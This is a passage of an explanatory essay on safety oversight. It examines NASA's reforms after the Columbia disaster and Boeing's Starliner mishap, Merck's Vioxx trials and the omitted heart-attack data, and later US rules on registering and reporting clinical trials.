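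Ham was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered a conflict of interest. The board held individuals responsible for their actions but warned that resignations and transfers would not solve the problem. It also blamed the White House and Congress for imposing tight budgets on an ambitious programme.

### Safety staff in the room

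Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before Challenger's launch. In 2003, safety representatives did attend the main meetings about the foam that struck Columbia, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

The Board attributed this partly to their dependence on the programme they were supposed to supervise. NASA had also cut safety staff to save money, assuming that contractors would take over the work, and one person held at least three safety posts. The agency still had no systematic way to spot trends, a gap that had helped hide the effect of cold on the O-rings.

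NASA adopted many of the Rogers Commission's proposals, but its managers later undid them. In 1996, for example, the agency moved control of the shuttle from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. It also gave more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw them. Each change saved money but reduced safety, and the savings were easier to see.

### An authority without a schedule

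The Board wanted to take technical decisions away from people who also had to launch on time. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to fly. Under this arrangement, the managers who needed the next launch could not have downgraded the October 2002 foam strike on their own.

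NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The centre runs tests and analyses independently of the programmes and can call on specialists from across the agency. This partly solves Bunn's problem, since a checker can now get a second technical opinion, but the centre gives advice and cannot stop a launch.

NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, then spread it through the field centres. Under the later arrangement, designated engineers, safety specialists and medical staff receive funding from outside the programme and can take a disagreement up their own chain of command. That chain and the programme's both end with the Administrator.

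In June 2006 the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off another part of its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery flew safely that July. Unlike Thiokol's objection in 1986, this one reached the person in charge, who answered it openly but was still free to overrule it.

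### Starliner

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began paying companies to carry its astronauts. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and it could not move forward until some of them worked again.

Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which describes NASA's investigation report. Tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. After the 2019 flight, NASA had also announced that a review team had found organisational as well as technical problems, and Boeing planned improvements.

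NASA was more careful about the return journey. It brought the Starliner capsule home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX craft the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving no spare for the axis it controlled, so one more failure would have killed anyone aboard.

In February 2026 NASA released its investigation report on Boeing's Starliner flight and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the two shuttle disasters, but also accidents without injuries if the damage or loss of control is serious enough. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts "influence engineering and operational decisions". He also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to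 Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

The Space Review reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. These were impressions given after a difficult mission, but Thiokol's engineers and the Debris Assessment Team had described the same reversal of the burden of proof.

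Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes across the team" (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*). In June 2026, the next Starliner flight, without a crew, was still up to a year away (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026).

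### Independent of whom?

NASA also has a permanent outside critic, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts. In 1985 the panel told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as a routine operational vehicle, and the Columbia investigators found that the agency was still doing so 18 years later.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel at first commended NASA's handling of the Starliner flight, as Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says members had seen no evidence of reprisals against people who raised safety concerns, but warns that "insidious norms" can wear safety down even without reprisals. NASA's investigators, who conducted 66 interviews, later found "cultural breakdowns". The panel was less likely to find these because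 it meets quarterly and does not normally carry out detailed technical analysis. In its next annual report, it asked for prompt declarations of mishaps and, according to NASA, listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

A separate budget and chain of command can protect a safety engineer from a programme manager, but they offer less protection when the pressure comes from the agency itself. NASA as a whole wanted two companies to succeed, and the Administrator, to whom the technical authorities ultimately answer, was responsible for that goal as well as for safety. Only a body outside NASA could be free of that pressure. The advisory panel is outside NASA, but it can't stop a flight and doesn't have the staff to produce its own technical evidence.

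## What did Merck's trials show about Vioxx, and who could see it?

Unlike NASA's advisory panel, the FDA can block a product, and its own doctors and statisticians examine the maker's data. The agency approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then American pharmacies had dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions for it.

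Merck gave the FDA the most important evidence in 2000, and the FDA published it in February 2001. Doctors kept prescribing Vioxx for another three and a half years, but the dates do not support the claim that Merck hid the danger from its regulator.

### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

Vioxx (rofecoxib) is an anti-inflammatory painkiller in the same family as ibuprofen and naproxen. The older drugs block both COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and swelling, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, estimated in his testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) that such bleeding killed 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its claimed advantage was safety.

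Blocking COX-2 alone could also make clots more likely. COX-1 helps blood platelets clump together, whereas COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which stops them clumping. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore reduces prostacyclin without reducing COX-1's effect on platelets.

Merck's scientists saw part of this problem early. In November 1996 they discussed whether older painkillers might protect the heart slightly, which would make Vioxx look worse by comparison. By April 1998 they also knew of a study by outside researchers with evidence that Vioxx reduced prostacyclin. Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer, replying to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) by Krumholz, Ross, Presler and Egilman, says that the company gave this study to the FDA before approval and had independent experts review suspected heart problems in later trials. Two of the four answered that Merck's submission left out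 the outside researchers' most important conclusion.

Merck's trials before approval were mostly short and gave only a faint signal of cardiovascular risk. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with one of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but if the drug had no effect, the placebo group would still have had one event or none about 23 percent of the time by chance. The FDA's medical reviewer noticed the difference and wrote that only a larger body of data could settle the matter, but the agency approved the drug without waiting for that data.

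### How Merck set up VIGOR

Merck had already begun a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 to show that Vioxx caused less stomach damage than naproxen, an older drug. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 mg of Vioxx a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the maximum that the FDA had approved for long-term use in osteoarthritis, a more common form of arthritis.

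VIGOR had no placebo group. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate Finance Committee that patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not have gone without pain relief for so long and would have left the trial.

The investigators also excluded anyone taking aspirin. Kweder defended this too, because aspirin can make the stomach bleed and would have made the comparison less clear. But the pharmacologist Harvey Berman writes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021) that Merck's emails show its scientists had also considered heart risks. In February 1997 Briggs Morrison warned colleagues that a trial without aspirin would produce more clots and "kill" the drug. Alise Reicin, later one of VIGOR's authors, suggested excluding people at high risk of heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

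VIGOR's patients had healthier hearts than many people who later took Vioxx. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate that in one study 42 percent of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Naproxen users in the community had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those in VIGOR.

Merck's critics and its lawyer disagree about how carefully the VIGOR trial tracked heart problems. Psaty said that cardiovascular events were not a planned safety outcome at the start. The cardiologists Karha and Topol (2004) wrote in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that the trial had no procedure set in advance for judging them. Mayer, the lawyer, says that Merck's expert panel did judge them. Egilman and Presler accept this but accuse Merck of removing 21 diagnoses from the panel's list on 29 December 1999, a week after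 the trial's safety board had asked for an analysis of heart events, and of backdating the change to October.

The safety board, outsiders who monitor a trial's results as they come in, had no cardiologist. Merck had chosen rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, a mix Mayer calls appropriate for a stomach trial. The board's chairman owned Merck stock and signed a consulting contract with the company 11 days before the trial ended. Another member, Alan Silman, said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* (2014) that in retrospect the board probably lacked some of the information it needed.

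### Five times as many heart attacks

The FDA's review of the complete data gave these rates:

| Events per 100 patients per year | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach and upper-gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Heart attacks | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, as Merck had hoped. Psaty calculated that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of them severe, but six more heart attacks. He called the choice between the two drugs exceedingly difficult, because most patients recover fully from stomach events, whereas about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

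Merck argued that Vioxx had not caused the extra heart attacks and that naproxen had prevented them in the other group. Naproxen makes platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, so the idea was reasonable. Without a placebo group, VIGOR could not test it. Let *v* be the heart attack rate on Vioxx, *n* the rate on naproxen, and *b* the rate the same patients would have had on neither drug. Then

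*v*/*n* = (*v*/*b*) × (*b*/*n*)

The first factor on the right is the harm from Vioxx, and the second is the protection from naproxen. VIGOR measured only their product, which was about five.

Other evidence can narrow down the two factors. If Vioxx were harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks. In 1996 Merck's own scientists assumed that aspirin prevents 25 to 30 percent, and later studies of patients in ordinary care found that naproxen prevented about 15 to 20 percent. Even if naproxen prevented 30 percent, Vioxx would have had to multiply the risk by 3.5 to produce the result.

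But VIGOR recorded only 24 heart attacks, so the ratio was uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.7 to 20.1. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would have had to prevent only about 40 percent of heart attacks to explain the difference. VIGOR alone therefore could not rule out Merck's explanation, though that explanation was unlikely to account for the whole difference.

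Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues on 9 March 2000 that the heart events were "clearly there" and probably came from the way the drug worked. In January 2001 he told Merck's chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference.

Merck later published a pooled analysis of its trials in the journal *Circulation* and found no excess of heart events on Vioxx compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. This was Merck's best evidence for the naproxen explanation. The FDA's reviewers objected to Merck's practice of combining trials of different lengths and doses, because many had been too short, or had used too little Vioxx, to reveal a risk.

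### The three missing heart attacks

VIGOR's results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 23 November 2000. The paper reported heart attacks in 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, but did not give the number of cases. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, giving the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx as 0.2. Berman argues that this obscured the danger, because readers have to invert the figure to learn that heart attacks were four or five times as common on Vioxx.

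The percentages came from 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Three more patients on Vioxx had also had heart attacks, making the true count 20 to four, as ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* (2005) reported. The two groups were almost the same size, so dividing the counts gives the relative risk:

17 ÷ 4 = 4.25 (as published)

20 ÷ 4 = 5.00 (with the three missing cases)

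For the paper, Merck stopped counting heart events earlier than stomach events, and the three heart attacks happened after the heart cut-off. Merck says it set the heart cut-off in advance. But stopping the count of harms before the count of benefits gives the harms less time to appear, and Singh complained that the authors had not told readers that the heart data were incomplete.

In December 2005 three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published an "expression of concern", a formal warning about an article. They had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 but believed the authors had learned of them too late to include them. Then a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit, showing that at least two authors had known more than four months before publication. The trade magazine MMM reported that the editors questioned the integrity of the heart data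 and asked for a correction.

The authors replied that the three cases did not change their conclusions. Mayer pointed out that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that the editors had waited almost five years to object. Berman also blames the editors, who could have asked for the number of heart attacks before publishing. The journal later sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

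The authors are right that the three omitted heart attacks made little difference to the argument about naproxen. To explain the ratio of 4.25 without them, naproxen would have had to prevent 76 percent of heart attacks, which is hardly more believable than the 80 percent required when they are included. A careful reader therefore had reason to worry about the article as published. This does not excuse the omission, since the authors had more than four months to add a sentence about the three cases.

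### Who knew what, and when

| Date | Evidence | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| By May 1999 | Short trials with a faint signal of heart risk | Merck and the FDA |
| March 2000 | VIGOR's main results | Merck; a press release told the public that naproxen patients had fewer heart attacks |
| June to August 2000 | VIGOR's findings, then the three later heart attacks | The FDA |
| November 2000 | Heart attack percentages, without the three cases | Readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
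| February 2001 | All 20 heart attacks and the FDA's own analysis | The FDA's advisory committee, and anyone who read the agency's website |
| April 2002 | VIGOR's heart results on the drug's label | Doctors and patients |
| September 2004 | Results of a placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe | The public |
| From 2004 | Merck's emails and unpublished trial data | Courts, Congress and some researchers |

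The FDA's reviewers did not accept Merck's explanation. Shari Targum, a medical officer at the agency, wrote in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported it. She thought naproxen would be the better choice for the heart.

The agency's outside advisers met on 8 February 2001. They agreed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and that doctors should hear about the extra heart events, but they did not press for a new trial. One of them, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, thought naproxen's protection might explain part of the difference. Six months later he and two colleagues, including Topol, wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that a trial of heart risk was "mandatory". Berman argues that the committee already had the evidence to say so in February.

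Merck's sales force gave doctors a quite different account. The day after the committee met, Merck told its representatives not to bring up VIGOR, according to the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman's (2005) *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, a review of more than 20,000 pages of company documents. If a doctor asked about the trial, the representatives were to say they could not discuss it. They could show the doctor a "Cardiovascular Card", which suggested that patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times as likely to die of heart attacks and strokes as patients on Vioxx.

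The figures on the card came from trials run before approval, in which fewer than 300 patients had taken the dose used in VIGOR for more than six months. An FDA reviewer told congressional staff that using those trials to compare death rates was "scientifically inappropriate". Waxman had no similar documents from other drug companies, so he could not say whether Merck's conduct was unusual.

In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck about its marketing and called the company's claim of a favourable heart-safety record "simply incomprehensible". But the label did not change until 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency had received the VIGOR results. Singh blamed the delay on a system in which the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The heart results went under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". According to David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, the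 new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Kweder defended the FDA's record. The new label advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, and the agency required Merck to watch for heart problems in its other trials and report what it found. The FDA also helped pay for a study of patient records at Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider in California. Kweder said that long-term placebo trials already under way offered the best chance of measuring the risk. Those trials were a sound way to learn the answer, but people kept taking the drug while the FDA waited for the results.

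Graham thought the FDA demanded too much proof of harm. He testified that the agency treated an approved drug as safe until someone could show with 95 percent certainty that it was not, much as NASA had expected Thiokol's engineers to prove the seals would fail. Reaching that certainty takes very large trials, and Merck had little commercial reason to pay for one. When Merck considered a trial of heart risk, a slide prepared for senior executives included the words "no compelling marketing need".

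### APPROVe and the withdrawal

In February 2000, Merck began APPROVe, the trial that later led it to withdraw Vioxx. Merck hoped to find a new use for the drug, and the trial tested whether it could prevent growths in the colon from returning. The investigators gave 1,287 patients 25 mg a day, half the dose used in VIGOR, and gave 1,299 patients a placebo.

Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks or strokes at a rate of 1.08 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.48 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.25 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.24 to 4.08). By a broader count, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had serious problems caused by clots. The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck took Vioxx off the market within days.

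Because a placebo cannot protect the heart, APPROVe showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk, which VIGOR had left uncertain. Naproxen might still have given some protection, so Merck's explanation could have been partly right. In APPROVe the two groups began to differ only after 18 months, but Karha and Topol noted that in VIGOR, at twice the dose, the difference had appeared within 30 days. The delay in APPROVe therefore did not show that shorter use was safe.

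Kweder credited the discovery to the FDA's insistence on monitoring the heart in long-term trials. Singh called it a lucky break, because Merck had designed APPROVe to win approval for another use and the trial was too small to detect a heart risk reliably. Both accounts can be true. The FDA made sure that heart attacks were counted, but nobody ran a trial designed to test whether Vioxx caused them.

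### Could anyone have known sooner?

Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials to see when the risk had become detectable. They concluded in the *Lancet* in 2004 that it was evident from the end of 2000, when those trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among more than 20,000 patients. VIGOR's 24 heart attacks would make up nearly half of that total, so the question about naproxen also applies to this analysis.

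In 2009, Krumholz and colleagues avoided that problem by analyzing only trials with a placebo group. They included unpublished data made available through lawsuits and found that the danger could have been detected as early as 2001. Krumholz has since put the increase in cardiovascular risk at about 30 percent, much less than APPROVe suggested.

Studies of patients in ordinary care gave mixed results. The studies Karha and Topol collected measured heart attacks in somewhat different ways, and their relative risks ranged from 1.0 (no increase) to 3.15 (at high doses). In the Kaiser study, Graham and his colleagues found that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, a rival drug that also targets COX-2, and 1.5 times as high with low-dose Vioxx. Merck called such studies flawed. Doctors had chosen who took which drug, so differences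 between patients could have produced some of the effect.

Merck also compared Vioxx with placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease. The 2002 label included results from these trials showing no increase in heart risk after 14 months. Singh told the Senate that patients on Vioxx had died at almost twice the rate of those on placebo, and that the label left this out. He did not give the number of deaths or their causes, so his testimony does not establish that Vioxx caused the deaths. But doctors who read the reassuring heart results also needed to know about them.

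### What the lawsuits revealed

Patients' lawsuits revealed much of what is known about the debate inside Merck. In one document, from August 2001, Morrison described a company analysis of the heart data as "wishful thinking". Other documents showed that Merck's marketing division had run a trial called ADVANTAGE largely to get doctors into the habit of prescribing Vioxx. Outsiders could not have learned that purpose from the published results, and [the trial-registration and reporting laws that followed] would not necessarily have exposed it either.

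Singh had asked for more of VIGOR's data in 2000 without success. In his lectures, he began to show a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to represent the missing data. He testified that Merck then warned him of serious consequences and that one of its vice-presidents complained to Singh's superiors at Stanford. After a colleague wrote to Merck's chief executive, the threats stopped at once, and Singh said that the company had since answered his requests promptly.

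The court records have their own biases, since lawyers look for documents that help their side. Mayer pointed out that *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* had four authors, all of whom had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, and that Krumholz and his assistants expected about $300,000. He added that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided by early 2007. Egilman and Presler replied that Merck could settle the dispute over its conduct by publishing its documents.

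Merck maintains that it acted responsibly, from the trials before approval to the voluntary withdrawal. British regulators investigated whether it had withheld data and decided in 2006 that they had too little evidence to prosecute. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay the US government $950 million in a settlement. Krumholz, despite his criticisms, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that "people believed in the drug" and that he had found nobody in Merck's emails who seemed to want to harm patients.

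### How many people were harmed?

Graham gave the Senate two estimates of how many Americans had suffered heart attacks or sudden cardiac death because of Vioxx. One, based on the Kaiser study, was nearly 28,000. The other, based on the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe, was 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died. Topol estimated that there were as many as 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

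Nobody counted these cases, because heart attacks are common and a doctor usually cannot tell whether a drug caused a particular one. The estimates depend on how many people took Vioxx, at what dose and for how long, and on how much it raised their risk. APPROVe's results imply about six extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Britain's drug regulator estimates about three extra clot-related events per 1,000 for COX-2 drugs in general. Using that figure would halve the estimated number of cases for the same number of patients.

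The answer also depends on what patients would have taken instead. Silman argues that nobody has proved Vioxx more dangerous to the heart than diclofenac, an older painkiller that stayed on the market. European regulators concluded in 2013 that diclofenac's heart risk was similar to that of the COX-2 drugs. Patients who switched from Vioxx to naproxen probably lowered their heart risk, but those who switched to diclofenac may not have.

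## Did the drug-trial reforms after Vioxx make results checkable?

People outside a drug company can check more about a trial today than they could in 2000. A public registry records what many trials were designed to measure, and American law requires the companies or institutions responsible for trials to post many of the results there. But by the FDA's count in 2026, nearly three in ten of the trials very probably covered by this law had no results posted, and the agency's public list of penalties showed no fines. Individual patient records, which are needed for a thorough re-analysis, still go mainly to the regulator.

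### The journals' rule

In September 2004, about three weeks before Merck withdrew Vioxx, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that began enrolling from July 2005. A lawsuit over a different drug had made the subject urgent. In June 2004, New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The editors could use an existing registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which a 1997 law had created for trials of treatments for serious diseases.

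Recording a study's design and outcomes publicly before its results are known is called preregistration. It makes it harder to hide an entire trial, since anyone can see that it began. It also makes it harder to measure many things and then present the most flattering one as the purpose of the study. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any single measure, and a trial has *k* unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false success is

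1 − 0.975^*k*

If a drug has no effect and each measure has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing a significant benefit, the chance that at least one will do so is 22 percent with ten independent measures and 40 percent with twenty. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers these figures, but readers can't allow for such false positives unless they know how many measures there were.

Preregistration would have helped less with the VIGOR trial, because Merck had chosen stomach problems as the main outcome in advance and reported them. A dated public entry might still have shown whether Merck planned from the start to stop counting heart attacks before it stopped counting stomach problems, though registries did not necessarily require that much detail.

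### The 2007 Act

Vioxx influenced the next two steps more directly. After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to examine how the country monitored drug safety. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), concluded that the FDA put far more effort into approving drugs than into monitoring them afterwards, and lacked clear powers to make companies act once a drug was on sale. It recommended compulsory registration of trials and public reporting of their results.

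Congress adopted much of this in the FDA Amendments Act of September 2007. Congress would have passed some law that month even without Vioxx, because the FDA's authority to collect the industry fees that pay for its reviews was about to expire. The scandal helped determine what else the act included.

The Act requires the sponsors of many trials to register them and post results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, whether or not the drug worked. For VIGOR, that deadline would have fallen in early 2001, about when the FDA published the heart data anyway. Merck might have obtained a delay, since sponsors can ask for one while they seek approval for a new use. The requirement could have mattered more for Merck's other trials, because some of their data became public only through lawsuits.

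The Act also lets the FDA order changes to a drug's label and safety studies after approval. With Vioxx, the agency had to negotiate the label's wording with Merck. Under the Act, once the FDA notifies a company of a new risk, the company has 30 days to propose a label change or explain why none is needed, and the agency can then order one.

Congress also told the FDA to do its own searches for drug harms. Doctors who treat a heart attack rarely suspect a painkiller, so voluntary reports often miss a rise in a common illness. The FDA built Sentinel, a network of insurers and health-care organisations that keep their records in a common format. To investigate a drug, the agency sends them a program that, for example, counts heart attacks among people who started each of two painkillers. They run it on their own computers and return the totals.

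Sentinel therefore lets the FDA investigate a suspicion without relying on the maker's data. But like the Kaiser study of Vioxx, it cannot fully rule out that differences between the patients who take each drug explain the results.

### Who posts results?

The reporting duty took a decade to become enforceable in practice, because the government did not settle exactly which trials it covered until a rule that took effect in January 2017. The first reports under that rule fell due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, downloaded the entire registry repeatedly and applied the legal criteria to each entry. By 16 September 2019, 4,209 trials were due:

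| Results posted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Drug companies' odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside government. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31.4 percent reported on time. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a deadline had passed, a company's trial was more likely than others to stay unreported.

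Half the trials had 57 participants or fewer, so the missing trials are not a third of all the evidence on drugs. The researchers also relied on sponsors' registry entries, though the law makes sponsors responsible for the entries' accuracy.

The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 percent of the trials highly likely to be covered had no results. The 2019 figure was 36.2 percent, but the drop may not be an improvement. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not say which period it had examined. The two counts may also define a covered trial differently.

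Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Neither count shows that the missing results were unfavourable. The National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists more mundane causes, such as slow data cleaning and poor tracking of deadlines. The 2019 figures partly support this explanation, since sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few. Even so, results that go unreported because of disorganisation are still unavailable to doctors.

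According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law's reporting duty also does not apply to most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including the earliest drug trials in humans. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. Investigators do not always register trials on time, either. Of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, 64 percent had registered in advance, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

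Where results do appear in the registry, readers can compare them with the journal article. Readers of the VIGOR article had no such entry to check for the three missing heart attacks. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) made this comparison for late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of them, though some discrepancies may be trivial.

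### Warnings without fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a trial's results are overdue. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a public notice of noncompliance, after which the sponsor has 30 days to correct the problem.

By spring 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight public notices since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists no fines against the eight recipients. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October.

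The few public notices suggest that enforcement works when the agency tries it. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The company had not responded to earlier letters but posted the results of its unsuccessful trial within a day of receiving the notice, according to *Another drug firm faces potential fines*, from the professional society RAPS. One prompt response proves little about other sponsors, but DeVito and colleagues also think weak enforcement probably explains the poor compliance.

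Outsiders have taken over part of the monitoring. Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute run a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors by how well they report, because the FDA does not publish such a list. The site relies on public registration, so a trial that was never registered would not appear on it.

### Did preregistration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that preregistration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later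 trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in those 12 trials. This supports the theory that earlier researchers sometimes chose their main outcome after seeing the results, but it does not show that they did.

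A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have reduced the number of successes. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The funding agency had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so there was no unregistered group from the same years for comparison. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop in successes.

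Among the listed trials whose main outcome was death or a cardiovascular event such as a stroke, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards. The overall decline is therefore hard to explain by the fact that many of the early successes were on measures such as blood pressure or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival.

The dates raise a more serious doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so many must have begun collecting data before they could register. Because they registered before publishing, registration could still have stopped their investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have shaped the original plans.

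Large trials often fail to find a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 of them, about 28 percent, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That is well above Kaplan and Irvin's 8 percent but well below the 57 percent they found before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin's study doesn't cover industry's own trials, and it doesn't measure the effect of the journals' 2004 rule, because the change it found came earlier. It suggests that preregistration is worthwhile but doesn't show how much it achieved.

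### What only the regulator sees

Companies still design, pay for and run most of the pivotal trials, on which approval mainly depends. But the FDA can demand more from these companies than a journal reader can. A company seeking approval normally submits records for each patient, and the agency's statisticians can use these to repeat the analysis or try a different one. Inspectors can visit a hospital and compare the submitted data with its medical files. The FDA can refuse approval if the company's answers are unsatisfactory.

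Journals and ClinicalTrials.gov usually give readers only totals and averages. For the VIGOR trial, a reader could not use the published percentages to apply the same cut-off date to heart attacks and stomach complications, because that required the date of every heart attack.

Even complete records contain only what a trial could measure. Yale researchers found that most pivotal trials had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. Suppose a trial gave 500 people Vioxx and 500 a placebo for six months. At the rates later seen in APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, about three heart attacks or strokes would be expected on Vioxx and one on placebo, a difference that no re-analysis could reliably distinguish from chance.

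The FDA has also begun to publish more of its own reasoning. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters explaining why it had turned down drugs. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* said that companies can no longer easily misrepresent the reasons for a rejection. But the letters are often redacted, and they don't include the patient records behind the agency's conclusions.

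### Approve now, study later

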